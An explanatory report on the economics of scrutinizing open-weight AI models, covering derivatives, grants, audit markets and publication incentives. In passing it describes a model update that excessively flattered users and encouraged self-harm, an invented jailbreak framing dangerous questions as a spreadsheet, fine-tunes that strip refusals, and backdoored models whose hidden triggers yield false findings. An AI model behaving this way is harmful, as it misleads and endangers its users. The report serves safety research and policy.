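# Who is paid to scrutinize open-weight AI models: grants, publication norms and security markets

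## What scrutiny of an open-weight model involves and who might pay for it

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download. Weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how the model responds to a request. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines, test it without asking permission, and change it. Well-known examples include Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Closed models stay on the developer's servers, and outsiders can use them only through an app or a programming interface.

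Companies that favour open release often argue that it makes models safer because many outsiders can inspect them. But inspection takes skilled labour and computing time, which somebody has to pay for or donate. The kinds of inspection that happen therefore depend a good deal on the available grants, salaries, careers and contracts.

### Weights, derivatives and hosts

A model is open-weight if its weights are available for download, whatever else the developer publishes. Many people call these models "open source", but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that most such releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline, which makes "open-weight" the more accurate term. The group works at Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and at Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models.

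A derivative is a model that someone makes by changing a released open-weight model. The usual method is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a small set of new examples to adapt it to a new task. Other users merge two models by combining their weights, prune a model by deleting parts of it, or quantize it by storing each number with less precision so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a model's safety training, so a good test result for the original may not hold for its derivatives.

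Some users deliberately weaken that training through safeguard removal, which means changing a model so that it no longer refuses requests its developer trained it to refuse. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that there are thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to remove safeguards. Most derivatives that the public can find are on a host, a platform such as Hugging Face that stores and distributes model files.

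Once users have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer cannot withdraw or update their copies. Casper and colleagues illustrate this by comparing two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that users were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. A host can delete its copy of the files, but copies on private disks keep working. A corrected version helps only those who choose to install it, and anyone who has modified the original model would have to redo their changes on the new one.

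### The "many eyes" claim

The argument that openness brings scrutiny comes from software. Its best-known version is by the programmer Eric Raymond, in *Release Early, Release Often*, a chapter of *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1999): "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." He named this Linus's Law after Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux. In the longer version, a large enough base of testers and co-developers will characterize almost every problem quickly, and the fix will be obvious to someone. Raymond accepted Torvalds's correction that the person who finds a problem is often not the person who understands it, and that finding it is the bigger challenge.

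Companies now make the same argument about model weights. In July 2026, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter with 25 signatories including Meta, Microsoft and Hugging Face, urged American policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models. The signatories cite the record of open-source software and argue that a broad community can examine open-weight models, identify vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. They also concede that modified versions are difficult to trace. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), Google and OpenAI had joined them within days, but Anthropic had not.

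Whether people can examine open-weight models is a separate question from whether they do. There is good support for the claim that they can. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek-R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model near the frontier. Thinking Machines, which develops the open-weight Inkling models, argues in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that the field understands how shallow refusals are only because researchers could study open weights directly. But the largest models need expensive hardware, and Casper and colleagues note that some major developers offer no consistent legal protection to good-faith testers or even put legal and technical obstacles in their way.

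The cryptographer Bruce Schneier, a firm supporter of open source, warned in *Open Source and Security* (1999) that publishing code does not mean anyone will examine it. He wrote that security researchers are busy, and that he could name a dozen open-source security libraries that nobody had ever evaluated. He said experts will spend the necessary time on a cipher only if they can publish research papers about it. Tse and colleagues reach a similar view of models, writing that the benefit of outside scrutiny is "not automatic" and depends on skills and coordination.

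Raymond's account also depended on conditions that open-weight models do not meet well. The Linux contributors he described used the software, chose their own tasks and sent fixes to a coordinating developer, who in the early years sometimes released more than one new version a day. An outsider who finds a flaw in a model's weights can seldom fix it by correcting a line of code. The developer usually has to train the model further and release it again.

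### Five kinds of work

"Scrutiny" covers at least five jobs, which differ in what they produce, who benefits, and how long a finding about one model version stays true and useful for the versions people run. To see how they differ, suppose a company releases Larch, a chat model with eight billion parameters. Within a month, four derivatives appear. A medical software firm fine-tunes Larch on clinical letters and sells the result as Larch-Clinic. A hobbyist quantizes Larch to fit on a laptop. An anonymous user trains away its refusals and uploads the result as Larch-Free. Someone else merges Larch-Free with Larch-Clinic and calls the result Willow, and nothing on Willow's page links it to Larch.

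**Finding a new flaw.** A doctoral student discovers that Larch will answer dangerous questions if the user presents them as a spreadsheet to complete. She writes an attack paper, which is one whose main contribution is to show or improve a way of making a model or system fail. The flaw remains in every existing copy of Larch for as long as people run it, and the method may stay useful longer if it works on other models. She gains a publication and developers learn what to fix in future models, but attackers can read the paper too.

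**Building a defence.** Another group devises a training method that makes Larch resist the spreadsheet trick and publishes it in a defence paper, meaning one whose main contribution is to prevent, detect or limit such failures. Any developer can adopt the method, and it stays useful until somebody finds a way round it. It does not protect copies of Larch already in use, and its benefits go mostly to users of future models.

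A **routine audit** runs a known list of tests on a model. Before a hospital buys Larch-Clinic, for example, someone ought to test whether it still refuses what Larch refused, and whether it leaks patients' names or invents doses. The audit yields a result for one model and no new method, and the result goes out of date when the firm ships its next version. The hospital and its patients benefit most, but other buyers also benefit if the result is public. A tampering evaluation, which tests what a model can do after someone has deliberately modified it, can be routine in this sense. Thinking Machines ran one on Inkling. Its staff fine-tuned variants to comply with harmful requests, tested them on weapons-related and hacking tasks, and found them comparable to open-weight models already available.

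**Replication.** A second laboratory repeats the spreadsheet attack with different prompts and finds that it succeeds half as often as the paper claimed. Replication gives readers a reason to trust or discount an earlier result, and it stays useful as long as others build on that result. Defences seem to need it. According to Casper and colleagues, defence papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples, while outside testers find that state-of-the-art defences withstand around several hundred training steps. One step usually processes several examples, so the gap is smaller than it looks, but it would still matter to a developer choosing a defence.

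**Continuous monitoring** is repeated, scheduled observation of newly released models and derivatives, with results reported to someone who can use them. A monitor would notice Larch-Free soon after its upload, test Willow, work out where Willow came from, and warn the host. Hosts and some outside groups already do parts of this work. The product is a series of alerts and a record over time, and it starts to lose value when the checks stop. Many people each benefit a little, and most of them will never hear of the monitor. The work is also technically hard. Casper and colleagues estimate that charting the ancestry of models across a platform such as Hugging Face would take millions of pairwise comparisons with current methods, on top of potentially thousands of new uploads a day, and those methods do not yet handle merged models like Willow.

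### Who might pay

Developers have the clearest reason to pay before release, when a bad result can still change the product. Thinking Machines gave four outside organizations (Scale AI, Handshake AI, FAR.AI and Apollo Research) early access to Inkling, but does not state the terms of their work. The company has also announced safety grants for outside researchers. Developers have less reason to pay after release, because they cannot fix other people's derivatives and usually earn nothing from them. Casper and colleagues believe there is currently limited private incentive to develop robust safeguards for frontier open-weight models.

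A developer's commitment to openness can also change. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in July 2025 that the company would have to be careful about what it open-sourced, as Fortune (2025) reported. A year later he was again presenting open source as the better path, according to Fortune (2026). Anyone relying on a developer to keep checking its old models should allow for such changes.

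Hosts are better placed to monitor derivatives because they receive the uploads and can delete them. Tse and colleagues describe hosting platforms as where oversight actually happens, but add that a developer's use restrictions do not reliably carry over to uploaded derivatives. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that Hugging Face can struggle to find and remove models that break its rules. Testing every upload would cost a host more as uploads increased, and most of the benefit would go to others.

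Security firms could sell the work to companies that run open-weight models, by searching model files for malicious code or testing how the models behave. There is some sign of interest. CrowdStrike, a large security firm, signed the July letter, and Semafor's *Nvidia launches new security initiative for open-source AI* (2026) describes an alliance of technology and cybersecurity companies that Nvidia launched three days later. Nvidia called there for "rigorous evaluation and rapid remediation", but this statement of aims gives no indication of who would fund checks on a model like Willow.

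Governments can pay for scrutiny themselves or make others pay. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute employs its own researchers, several of whom co-wrote the paper by Casper and colleagues. The European Union instead places the expense on developers. According to Tse and colleagues, the Code of Practice under its AI Act requires developers of openly licensed general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them and report serious incidents. Philanthropies can support work that has no customer, usually through fixed-term grants.

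Universities pay researchers salaries and, less visibly, reward them with career advancement. A lecturer whose promotion depends on publications has a reason to study Larch if the work will produce a paper, and much less reason to rerun last year's tests on Larch-Clinic. Casper and colleagues describe research on technical safeguards as a high-risk investment with limited reward, because any safeguard for an open-weight model resists tampering only up to a point.

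Unpaid volunteers may also scrutinize models. Raymond thought that Linux contributors worked for an "ego-satisfying piece of the action" and for the sight of constant improvement. Some model developers take part in flaw bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws. These suit the student with the spreadsheet trick, but someone who checks Larch-Clinic carefully and finds nothing wrong receives no reward.

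### What the evidence can show

Funding and career incentives may favour new attacks over upkeep. No single kind of evidence can test this, because each bears on only a narrower question.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Economic theory | Which work people will tend to underpay for, given who benefits | The size of the shortfall |
| Grant documents | What funders ask for and how long they pay | What grantees deliver, and what they would have done anyway |
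| Counts of papers | What researchers publish, and in what proportions | Why they chose those subjects |
| A series of related studies | What each new paper added to the last | Whether other topics follow the same course |
| Cost data and surveys | Which experiments a laboratory can afford | What its staff would do with more money |
| Repeated tests | Whether a finding holds, and for how long | Who would pay to repeat the test regularly |
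| Commercial markets | What customers buy | Whether a missing product lacks buyers or a working method |
| History of open-source software funding | What changed once money arrived | How far the lesson applies to files that nobody can recall |
| An inventory of present monitors | Who publicly watches which models at a given date | Private monitoring |

Casper and colleagues read the technical reports and model cards of ten of the most-downloaded model families released in 2025. Six mentioned curating training data for safety, one (gpt-oss) reported a tampering evaluation, and none mentioned training the model to resist tampering. The researchers warn that developers may have done work they didn't report. Developers may also not have done the work, or may have lacked a method that worked.

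Neither grant calls nor paper counts are enough to show why researchers choose the work they do. A call for new attacks on models such as Larch shows what a funder wanted, but the student might have looked for the spreadsheet trick without it. She may also have a government stipend, free computing credits from a developer and hopes of a university post, in which case no single payer explains her choice. If attack papers turned out to outnumber defence papers by five to one, the reason might be that conference reviewers prefer attacks, that attacks cost less to carry out, or that more defences fail before anyone writes them up. Telling these explanations apart would require acceptance rates for both kinds of paper and the cost of both kinds of experiment.

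## Economic theory: why routine checking tends to be underpaid

Economists have three standard reasons to expect too little routine checking of open-weight models. Its benefits spread over many people, each of whom can leave the others to pay for it. Scientists give most credit to whoever reports a result first, so those who check it get less. Buyers also struggle to tell a careful audit from a careless one. Each argument has exceptions, some of which may well apply to open-weight models.

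### Monitoring as a public good

A public good benefits many people, and it is hard to exclude any of them. Paul Samuelson gave the idea its modern form in 1954. Critics attacked it, but public goods now feature in almost all textbooks, according to *Fifty Years after Samuelson's "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure"* (2009).

Suppose 1,000 firms run Larch, the invented chat model, or one of its derivatives. A monitor that watched new derivatives and published warnings would save each firm $2,000 a year and cost $500,000 a year to run. (These figures are invented too.) Together the firms would save $2 million a year, four times the cost. But a single firm that paid for the monitor would spend $500,000 to save $2,000.

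If the firms shared the cost equally, each would pay $500 and come out $1,500 ahead. But a firm that dropped out would keep its full $2,000 in savings, because the other 999 would each pay about 50 cents more and the monitor would keep running. If too many firms dropped out, the scheme would collapse, because with fewer than 250 members, each would owe more than it saved. A contract that took effect only once 900 firms had signed would make it safe to sign early, but someone would still have to find those firms and negotiate with them.

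Firms buy too little monitoring for the same reason. By Samuelson's rule, a society should add monitoring until the last hour costs as much as it is worth to all users together. A firm buying for itself stops when the last hour costs as much as it is worth to that firm. With 1,000 identical firms, it stops when one more hour would be worth 1,000 times as much to the group as it costs.

People who produce information are especially likely to be underpaid. The National Academies' *The Role of Scientific and Technical Data and Information in the Public Domain* (2003), drawing on work by Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow, explains that once a discoverer reveals new knowledge, others can share in it at little extra cost, so they have no reason to offer to pay for producing it. A public warning about Willow, the untraced merger of two Larch derivatives, would be this kind of knowledge.

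However, monitoring does not exactly fit the textbook definition of a public good, which the economist James Buchanan called "highly restrictive" in *Pure and Impure Public Goods*. A monitor could keep its warnings private and sell them, and at $1,000 a year it would break even with 500 subscribers. The other 500 firms would then miss warnings that cost almost nothing to send, but they would still benefit without paying if a host deleted Willow after a tip from the monitor. Subscriptions can therefore support some monitoring, but probably less than the firms would find it worthwhile to buy together.

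### The reward for being first

Governments and universities pay for much knowledge that no single buyer would finance. Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues (1996) describe science as a non-market system that treats knowledge as a pure public good. It uses priority, the credit for reporting a result first, to encourage scientists to disclose what they find. This reduces the free-rider problem for discoveries, but much less for checks on them.

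Philosophers disagree about whether the priority rule serves society well. Michael Strevens, in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), defends it as an efficient way to spread effort across competing research programmes. Once one team has established a fact, a second discovery of it adds little, so there is little reason to reward it. Felipe Romero, in *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017), objects that this defence depends on strong assumptions about whether first findings can be replicated, and that the rule systematically discourages the work that would test them. His objection has some force for AI safety, where Casper and colleagues report a gap between the claims in defence papers and the results of outside testing.

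A simple formula shows how the rule could affect a researcher's choice of project:

expected reward = (chance of publication × career value of the paper) − cost

The table applies it to three projects on Larch. All the numbers are invented, and "career value" is the rough monetary value of better job prospects.

| Project | Chance of publication | Career value | Cost | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
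| Attack paper | 50% | $60,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Replication | 25% | $30,000 | $12,000 | −$4,500 |
| One year of monitoring | 20% | $40,000 | $80,000 | −$72,000 |

Given these numbers, the researcher writes the attack paper, even though the replication takes less work. Monitoring ranks last because it takes a year of work and yields at most one paper.

The ranking depends on the kind of replication. A replication that overturns a well-known defence is itself a new finding. If it has a 50% chance of publication and a career value of $50,000, its expected reward rises to $13,000, almost as much as the attack paper's. Researchers seldom know beforehand how a replication will turn out, but they can choose targets that look breakable. The priority rule therefore mainly discourages replications that are likely to confirm an earlier result.

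In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) measured the penalty for coming second in structural biology, where teams sometimes unknowingly race to describe the same protein. They found 1,611 such races in a database where scientists deposit structures before publication. The losing papers were only 2.6% less likely to be published than the winners and received 21% fewer citations. They therefore got 44% of each pair's citations, which Hill and Stein call "far from a winner-take-all division".

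This weakens the strict version of the priority argument, but it may understate the penalty for replication. The losing teams had finished their work before the winner's paper came out, whereas a replicator starts afterwards. Hill and Stein find that top journals rarely, if ever, accept papers whose authors lost the race before submitting. Researchers also choose projects based on the penalty they expect, and the 822 structural biologists who answered Hill and Stein's survey expected the loser to receive 59% fewer citations, almost three times the measured penalty. It is unclear how far results from structural biology, where each question has one right answer, carry over to AI.

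Rewarding novelty also doesn't guarantee ambitious work. In an economic model by Mandler (2011), scientists who pick the projects with the highest expected value may choose slight variations on existing work over new lines of research that would eventually produce more. An attack that slightly changes last year's method still counts as new, and it probably takes little effort to write up.

### Judging an audit, and paying for it

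A hospital deciding whether to buy Larch-Clinic, the version fine-tuned on clinical letters, has a private reason to want an audit but has difficulty knowing whether the audit is any good. George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) analyses this kind of problem through the example of used cars. Sellers know which cars are bad but buyers do not, so buyers offer a price that reflects average quality. Owners of good cars refuse that price and withdraw, average quality falls, and buyers lower their offers again.

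The market for audits could fail in the same way. Suppose a thorough audit costs $40,000 to perform and is worth $60,000 to the hospital, while a superficial one costs $5,000 and is worth nothing. If the hospital cannot tell them apart and thinks each equally likely, it will pay at most $30,000. Thorough auditors cannot work at that price, and once they leave, the hospital has no reason to pay anything, even though a thorough audit is worth $20,000 more than it costs. The hospital may not learn much from experience either, because a report that finds no problems looks the same whether the model is sound or the auditor barely looked.

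In many industries, the party under inspection chooses and pays the inspector. If the firm selling Larch-Clinic hires the auditor, the auditor may lose next year's contract after an unfavourable report. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied this arrangement in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants hired their own pollution auditors (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). The auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when true emissions were typically higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then cut their emissions.

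Auditing a model differs from measuring smoke because testers may disagree about what counts as a harmful answer. If Larch-Clinic's weights and the list of tests are both public, anyone can repeat the audit and check whether it was too lenient. But a vendor that knows the tests can also train the model to pass them.

### Why the shortage might not appear

One large user could pay for all the monitoring itself. Suppose a cloud company that runs Larch for thousands of customers expects to lose $700,000 a year without warnings. It would gain by paying the entire $500,000 even if nobody else contributed. If it published the warnings, smaller firms would get them free. But it might keep them private, and it would focus on the derivatives its own customers use. Another large host or a government department could have similar reasons to pay.

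Reputation might attract volunteers, as Raymond believed it did for Linux. Someone who keeps a respected public record of Larch derivatives could get job offers, speaking invitations and the gratitude of other users without publishing a journal article. A volunteer who enjoys the work may find it almost no burden. The table above omits these rewards, so it may exaggerate how unattractive monitoring is. The rewards are likely to be strongest for popular models and dramatic finds, and the volunteer may stop updating the record after taking a full-time job.

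Automated testing could have a larger effect. If software reduced the cost of monitoring from $500,000 to $1,500 a year, any of the 1,000 firms would gain even if it paid the full cost itself. At $50,000, a group of 30 firms could split the cost and still come out ahead. Lower costs would also make replication worthwhile for more researchers. But cheaper computing and software also help people produce derivatives, so the number of models to test may grow as each test gets cheaper. People would still have to confirm the alarms, persuade hosts to act and keep the tests up to date.

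### The case for rewarding verification

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, July 2026) proposes eight principles for research on whether AI systems are safe and follow human intentions. One principle requires at least one independent, hostile replication of any major safety claim. Navaie calls for third-party audits and independent verification to be "rewarded at least as highly as original discovery".

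In the invented example, equal reward would be enough to make replication worthwhile. With the attack paper's 50% chance of publication and $60,000 career value, a replication would have an expected return of $18,000 after costs, more than the attack. Monitoring on the same terms would still lose $50,000, so someone would also need to cover its costs. Navaie proposes that funders set aside 5–10% of their safety research budgets for teams trying to refute high-profile claims. A lottery would select some of the most consequential claims for independent checks, so that laboratories could not choose what outsiders test. These measures address the auditor's conflict of interest, but they would pay for checks on research claims, not for routine monitoring of derivatives like Willow.

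The evidence that verification is scarce comes from two small exercises. In one, a pilot, Navaie coded ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, third-party audit or external adversarial test of its central claim. The 95% confidence interval for the share of papers that do is 0 to 27.8%. Only one person did the coding, and the measure misses any check made after publication, since the paper could not have cited it.

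The second exercise scored eight influential papers on a scale from 0 to 2. A verification score of 1 means strong internal checks but no documented independent ones. Navaie writes that verification scored "near zero" across all groups of papers, but the reported averages show this only for the two papers on adversarial testing, which averaged 0. The four papers on learning from human preferences averaged 0.75, and one paper on models' internal workings and one on robustness each scored 1.

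The scoring rules confine coders to a paper, its supplements and the material it links to, so they can miss a test that other researchers publish elsewhere. The robustness paper by Madry and colleagues is an example. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tested its defence independently in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) and found that its claims held up.

Establishing a shortage of verification in the economic sense requires both a reliable finding that it is rare and evidence that more of it would be worth the cost. Navaie supports the second point with comparisons to aviation and nuclear power and with the severity of possible failures, but acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether papers that score higher lead to better outcomes. Navaie therefore gives reasons to suspect a shortage but mostly assumes there is one.

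The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists monitoring of the wider AI ecosystem among the tools needed to manage open-weight models. It adds that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods are not enough without stronger incentives and accountability. This expert opinion also supports, but does not prove, an explanation based on incentives, at least for those incidents. The paper does not estimate how much monitoring would be worth buying.

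### What each argument predicts

If the public-good argument is right, ordinary users will contribute little to monitoring whose results everyone can see, and governments, philanthropies, hosts and a few very large users will pay for it. Products a buyer can keep to itself, such as scans of its own model files, should sell better than public reports. A shared monitor that hundreds of ordinary firms supported voluntarily for years would be evidence against the argument.

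The priority rule predicts many small variations on known attacks, few replications that only confirm a result, and monitoring projects that stop after the first paper. This explanation would be much less convincing if leading conferences accepted confirmatory replications as readily as new findings. The ratio of attack papers to defence papers is a weaker test, because the first person to devise a defence also earns priority.

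If unequal information affects auditing, audits that vendors pay for should report fewer problems than audits of the same model with other sponsors, and buyers should pay little extra for thorough work. Close agreement between the two kinds of audit would suggest that the conflict of interest matters less than it did in Gujarat. Researchers could make this comparison directly because open weights let different auditors test identical copies of a model.

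A grant that paid full salaries for monitoring would help to separate the first two explanations. If many qualified people applied, that would suggest money had been the main obstacle; if researchers still preferred to write attack papers at equal pay, that would point to career credit. If automated testing became cheap enough for a single firm to afford and regular monitoring remained rare, the free-rider problem could no longer explain why.

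## Grant documents: what funders ask for and how long they pay

If ordinary users won't pay for shared monitoring, governments and philanthropies are the most likely alternative funders. In their calls for proposals, six programmes that fund research on AI safety and security mostly ask for new methods and new studies. None lists repeated checks of released models or derivatives among its priorities, although some have terms broad enough to allow such work. Two smaller awards from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), meant to protect scientists who use AI models, come closest to paying for upkeep.

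### Six programmes compared

Only one of the six is specifically for open-weight models, and a developer pays for it. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants*, from August 2026, describes awards of up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for fine-tuning models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI back a broader fund, the AI Safety Fund, which began in late 2023 with over $10 million from them and several philanthropies. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, now runs it. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from December 2025, names 11 recipients sharing more than $5 million.

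The UK's AI Security Institute leads the Alignment Project, which looks for ways to make advanced AI systems act as people intend. The institute's *The Alignment Project* puts the first round at over £27 million for more than 60 projects. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of this, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026). Other backers include Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and public bodies in Canada and Australia.

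Non-profit funders run the remaining three programmes. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, planned in its *Request for Proposals* to spend about $40 million on technical AI safety over five months of 2025. Schmidt Sciences closed a call on trustworthy AI in May 2026. The call's terms appear in *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI Grant*, a notice from Oregon State University to its staff. The Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* covers security technology for AI, and the institute awards $4.5–5.5 million a year.

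| Programme | Total | Award size | Duration | Names open-weight models? | What the funder favours | Room for audits, replication or upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines | Not stated | Up to $50,000 in credits | Up to 6 months | Yes | Relevance, feasibility, valid measurements, methods that others can reuse | List of topics is open-ended; some negative results welcome |
| Alignment Project (AI Security Institute) | Over £27m in first round | £50,000–£1m | Not stated in its overview | No | Ways to reduce risks from misaligned AI | Research on evaluation, monitoring and attack testing |
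| Open Philanthropy, 2025 call | About $40m planned | Usually $50,000–$5m | Single projects usually 6 months–2 years | Not in its summary of topics | Eight preferred topics out of 21 | General support for organizations could cover upkeep |
| Schmidt Sciences, 2026 call | Not stated | Up to $1m, or $1–5m and above | 1–3 years | No | Ambitious projects that join several laboratories | Research on evaluation; routine checks fit poorly |
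| AI Safety Fund (Frontier Model Forum) | Over $10m | About $450,000 on average in second round | Not stated in its announcements | No | New evaluation methods at first, narrowly scoped projects now | Aims include standardized independent evaluations |
| Foresight Institute | $4.5–5.5m a year | Usually $10,000 to over $300,000 | Short or multi-year | No | Practical security tools that can scale | Has funded a database of AI security incidents |

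### What the funders favour

Several funders explicitly ask for novelty. For its first round, the AI Safety Fund sought research on "new methods" of evaluation, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. Open Philanthropy's preferred topics include "new techniques" for finding inputs that make AI agents do what their developers tried to prevent. The AI Security Institute's *AISI Challenge Fund* describes a smaller British programme that offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project to fill research gaps. Research Connect's *AISI Challenge Fund*, a listing for applicants, gives one of the programme's aims as funding "novel, cutting-edge research projects". Schmidt Sciences was most interested in large proposals that would change "what the field believes is possible". A careful audit of Larch-Clinic could matter a great deal to a hospital and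 still not do that.

The funders do not clearly prefer attacks to defences, however. Open Philanthropy marked eight of its 21 topics as favourites, and four of those eight concern adversarial testing, in which one team tries to break what another has built. Three of the four ask for ways to expose failures and one asks for better training methods. But the philanthropy presents this whole group as a route to robust safety techniques. The AI Security Institute's *How to apply* invites projects that "develop mitigations". Thinking Machines puts defensive work at the top of its list:

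- training that improves defenders' skills more than attackers';
- filters that remove hazardous material from training data;
- safeguards that survive later fine-tuning.

The AI Safety Fund's awards show the same pattern. Judging by their titles, six of the 11 projects in its second round are benchmarks, evaluations or other measurements. Only one, Faculty AI's work on automated red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses) for biological risks, mentions attack testing in its title. None of the titles describes a regular service or a repeat of an earlier study. On this evidence, grant funding favours new work over repeated work much more than it favours attacks over defences.

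Replication can still qualify if the applicant presents it as a new question. Thinking Machines wants to know which effects of narrow fine-tuning are "quirks of specific setups" and which are robust, which would require repeating published experiments with other models and data. The company adds that negative results or proofs of impossibility could help establish the limits of tamper-resistant safeguards. The criteria in its *Safety Research Grants*, which explains how to apply, include how easily others can implement, reproduce and apply a method. A team that wanted to retest a published defence on ten open-weight models would therefore have a reasonable case.

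An audit of a single model has a weaker case for funding from Thinking Machines. The company invites work on the worst that a model could do after release, including evaluations based on hostile fine-tuning, but it asks how to estimate that risk in general and how the risk grows with an attacker's time, data and effort. Running an existing tampering evaluation on Larch would answer neither question, though the result might help anyone deciding whether to install Larch.

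Some grant rules exclude ordinary derivatives. In its first round, the AI Safety Fund would pay only for research on deployed versions of state-of-the-art, general-purpose models. Larch, with eight billion parameters, would probably not have qualified, and the merged model Willow would have been even less likely to. The rule makes sense for a small fund focused on the most capable systems, but it meant that the fund's stated aim of enabling "independent, standardized evaluations" did not extend to most of the models on a host such as Hugging Face.

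### How long the money lasts

Where funders state a project duration, it is mostly between six months and three years. The invented Larch monitor costs $500,000 a year to run. A Thinking Machines grant is worth about five weeks of that, and it comes as credits that cannot be used for salaries. For the larger programmes, the length of the grant is more of an obstacle than its size. A $1.5 million grant from Schmidt Sciences could run the monitor for three years. Open Philanthropy's usual maximum of $5 million would cover ten years, but it expected a single project to last no more than about two.

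A monitor could apply again when its grant ran out, but the programme might no longer exist. When the UK government announced the Alignment Project's first awards in February 2026, it said a second round would open that summer. By mid-August, the AI Security Institute had written on the project's website that applications were closed and that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

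Other programmes have changed too. The Meridian Institute, which originally managed the AI Safety Fund, announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Frontier Model Forum took over the fund and, according to its *AI Safety Fund*, will spend the remaining money on narrowly scoped research into urgent bottlenecks. The Foresight Institute told applicants that it was shifting its focus and would support only a few exceptional projects in its third-quarter round. It funds multi-year work, but may pay in instalments and make the later ones depend on progress.

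Changes like these do limited harm to a two-year study that already has its money, but they are more serious for a monitoring project, which has to keep running. An organization that started monitoring Larch derivatives in early 2026, expecting to apply to the second British round, would have had to find another funder within months.

### Credits instead of cash

Some grants consist partly or wholly of computing time. The Alignment Project offered cash and up to £5 million in Amazon Web Services cloud credits, according to CIFAR, the Canadian research organization that helped fund it. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US government pilot programme, gives researchers time on large machines. Through it, a team at Florida Atlantic University received 10,000 GPU hours to develop a defence for models that handle images and text, as Nussbaum reports in *Dr. Ahmed Imteaj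 Awarded NSF NAIRR Pilot Grant* (2026). That is equivalent to running one GPU (graphics processor), the kind of chip that runs most AI models, continuously for nearly 14 months.

Computing credits suit experiments that need many training runs. A team could use them to fine-tune Larch in 50 different ways and record which ones removed its refusals. Credits help university groups that have staff and students but cannot afford much computing. They are less useful for monitoring, which also needs paid staff.

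Tinker credits also work only on Tinker, so Thinking Machines' choice of models and features limits what a researcher can test. A grant of $50,000 in credits probably costs the company less than $50,000 in cash, since the list price of a computing service normally includes a margin. The sums in the table are therefore not strictly comparable.

### Two awards closer to upkeep

One job in VERITAS, a project at the University of Illinois, consists largely of routine checks. *NSF backs new effort to secure scientific AI* (2026), from the university's School of Information Sciences, gives the project's budget as $896,000 over three years. Anita Nikolich, who leads the project, is concerned with failures that ordinary security tools miss. For example, a scientist might download a model that contains no recognizable malware and works normally until a particular input triggers hidden behaviour, which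 could produce a plausible but false scientific finding.

The project will pilot an "AI Assurance Engineer" post at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, which provides computing to researchers. The engineer will review selected AI projects before they go into use. The work includes scanning model files for unsafe or malicious behaviour, checking the surrounding software for vulnerabilities, and assessing the risks of autonomous agents, which may have permission to alter data or operate laboratory tools. Much of this is routine audit, and none of the six larger programmes explicitly offers to pay for such a post.

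VERITAS still falls well short of continuous monitoring. The engineer will examine only selected projects that are technically novel, so a chemist who downloads a common derivative may get no review. The checks come before deployment, and the announcement describes no schedule for repeating them and no public record of the results. The project has about $299,000 a year, which must also pay for student exercises and a trial of standard documents that record where models and datasets came from and how people changed them. If Willow's maker had completed such a document honestly, users could have seen the link to Larch. The centre will need another funder if it wants to keep the engineer's post after the pilot.

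VERITAS also had to compete for money with projects in other areas of computer security. NSF funds it through the Cybersecurity Innovation for Cyberinfrastructure programme. In one solicitation, NSF planned to spend a total of $8–12 million on 12 to 20 awards. The subjects included security datasets, the resilience of research computing, and the provenance of data used in AI.

Indiana University's project has more money and focuses more closely on open models. The Russian technology site iXBT reported the $1.18 million NSF grant in *Университет Индианы займётся поиском уязвимостей в открытых ИИ-моделях* ("Indiana University to search for vulnerabilities in open AI models"). A team led by Sagar Samtani will first identify the open models that scientists use most and map their flaws. It will then build tools, partly based on AI, that help scientists assess risks, choose safer alternatives and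 generate patches. Finally, it will test the tools with Jetstream2, an NSF cloud service that supports hundreds of federal research projects.

The map of flaws will go out of date as scientists adopt new models, so the project counts as upkeep only if someone repeats the mapping. iXBT gives no schedule for repeating it and doesn't say how long the grant lasts. The tools could make the mapping easy to repeat, and the partnership with Jetstream2 offers a way to reach regular users. Undergraduates at the university started similar work in summer 2023, collecting models from Hugging Face and checking their source code for vulnerabilities. A gift from the AI security company Robust Intelligence made this possible, according to the university's Kelley School of Business.

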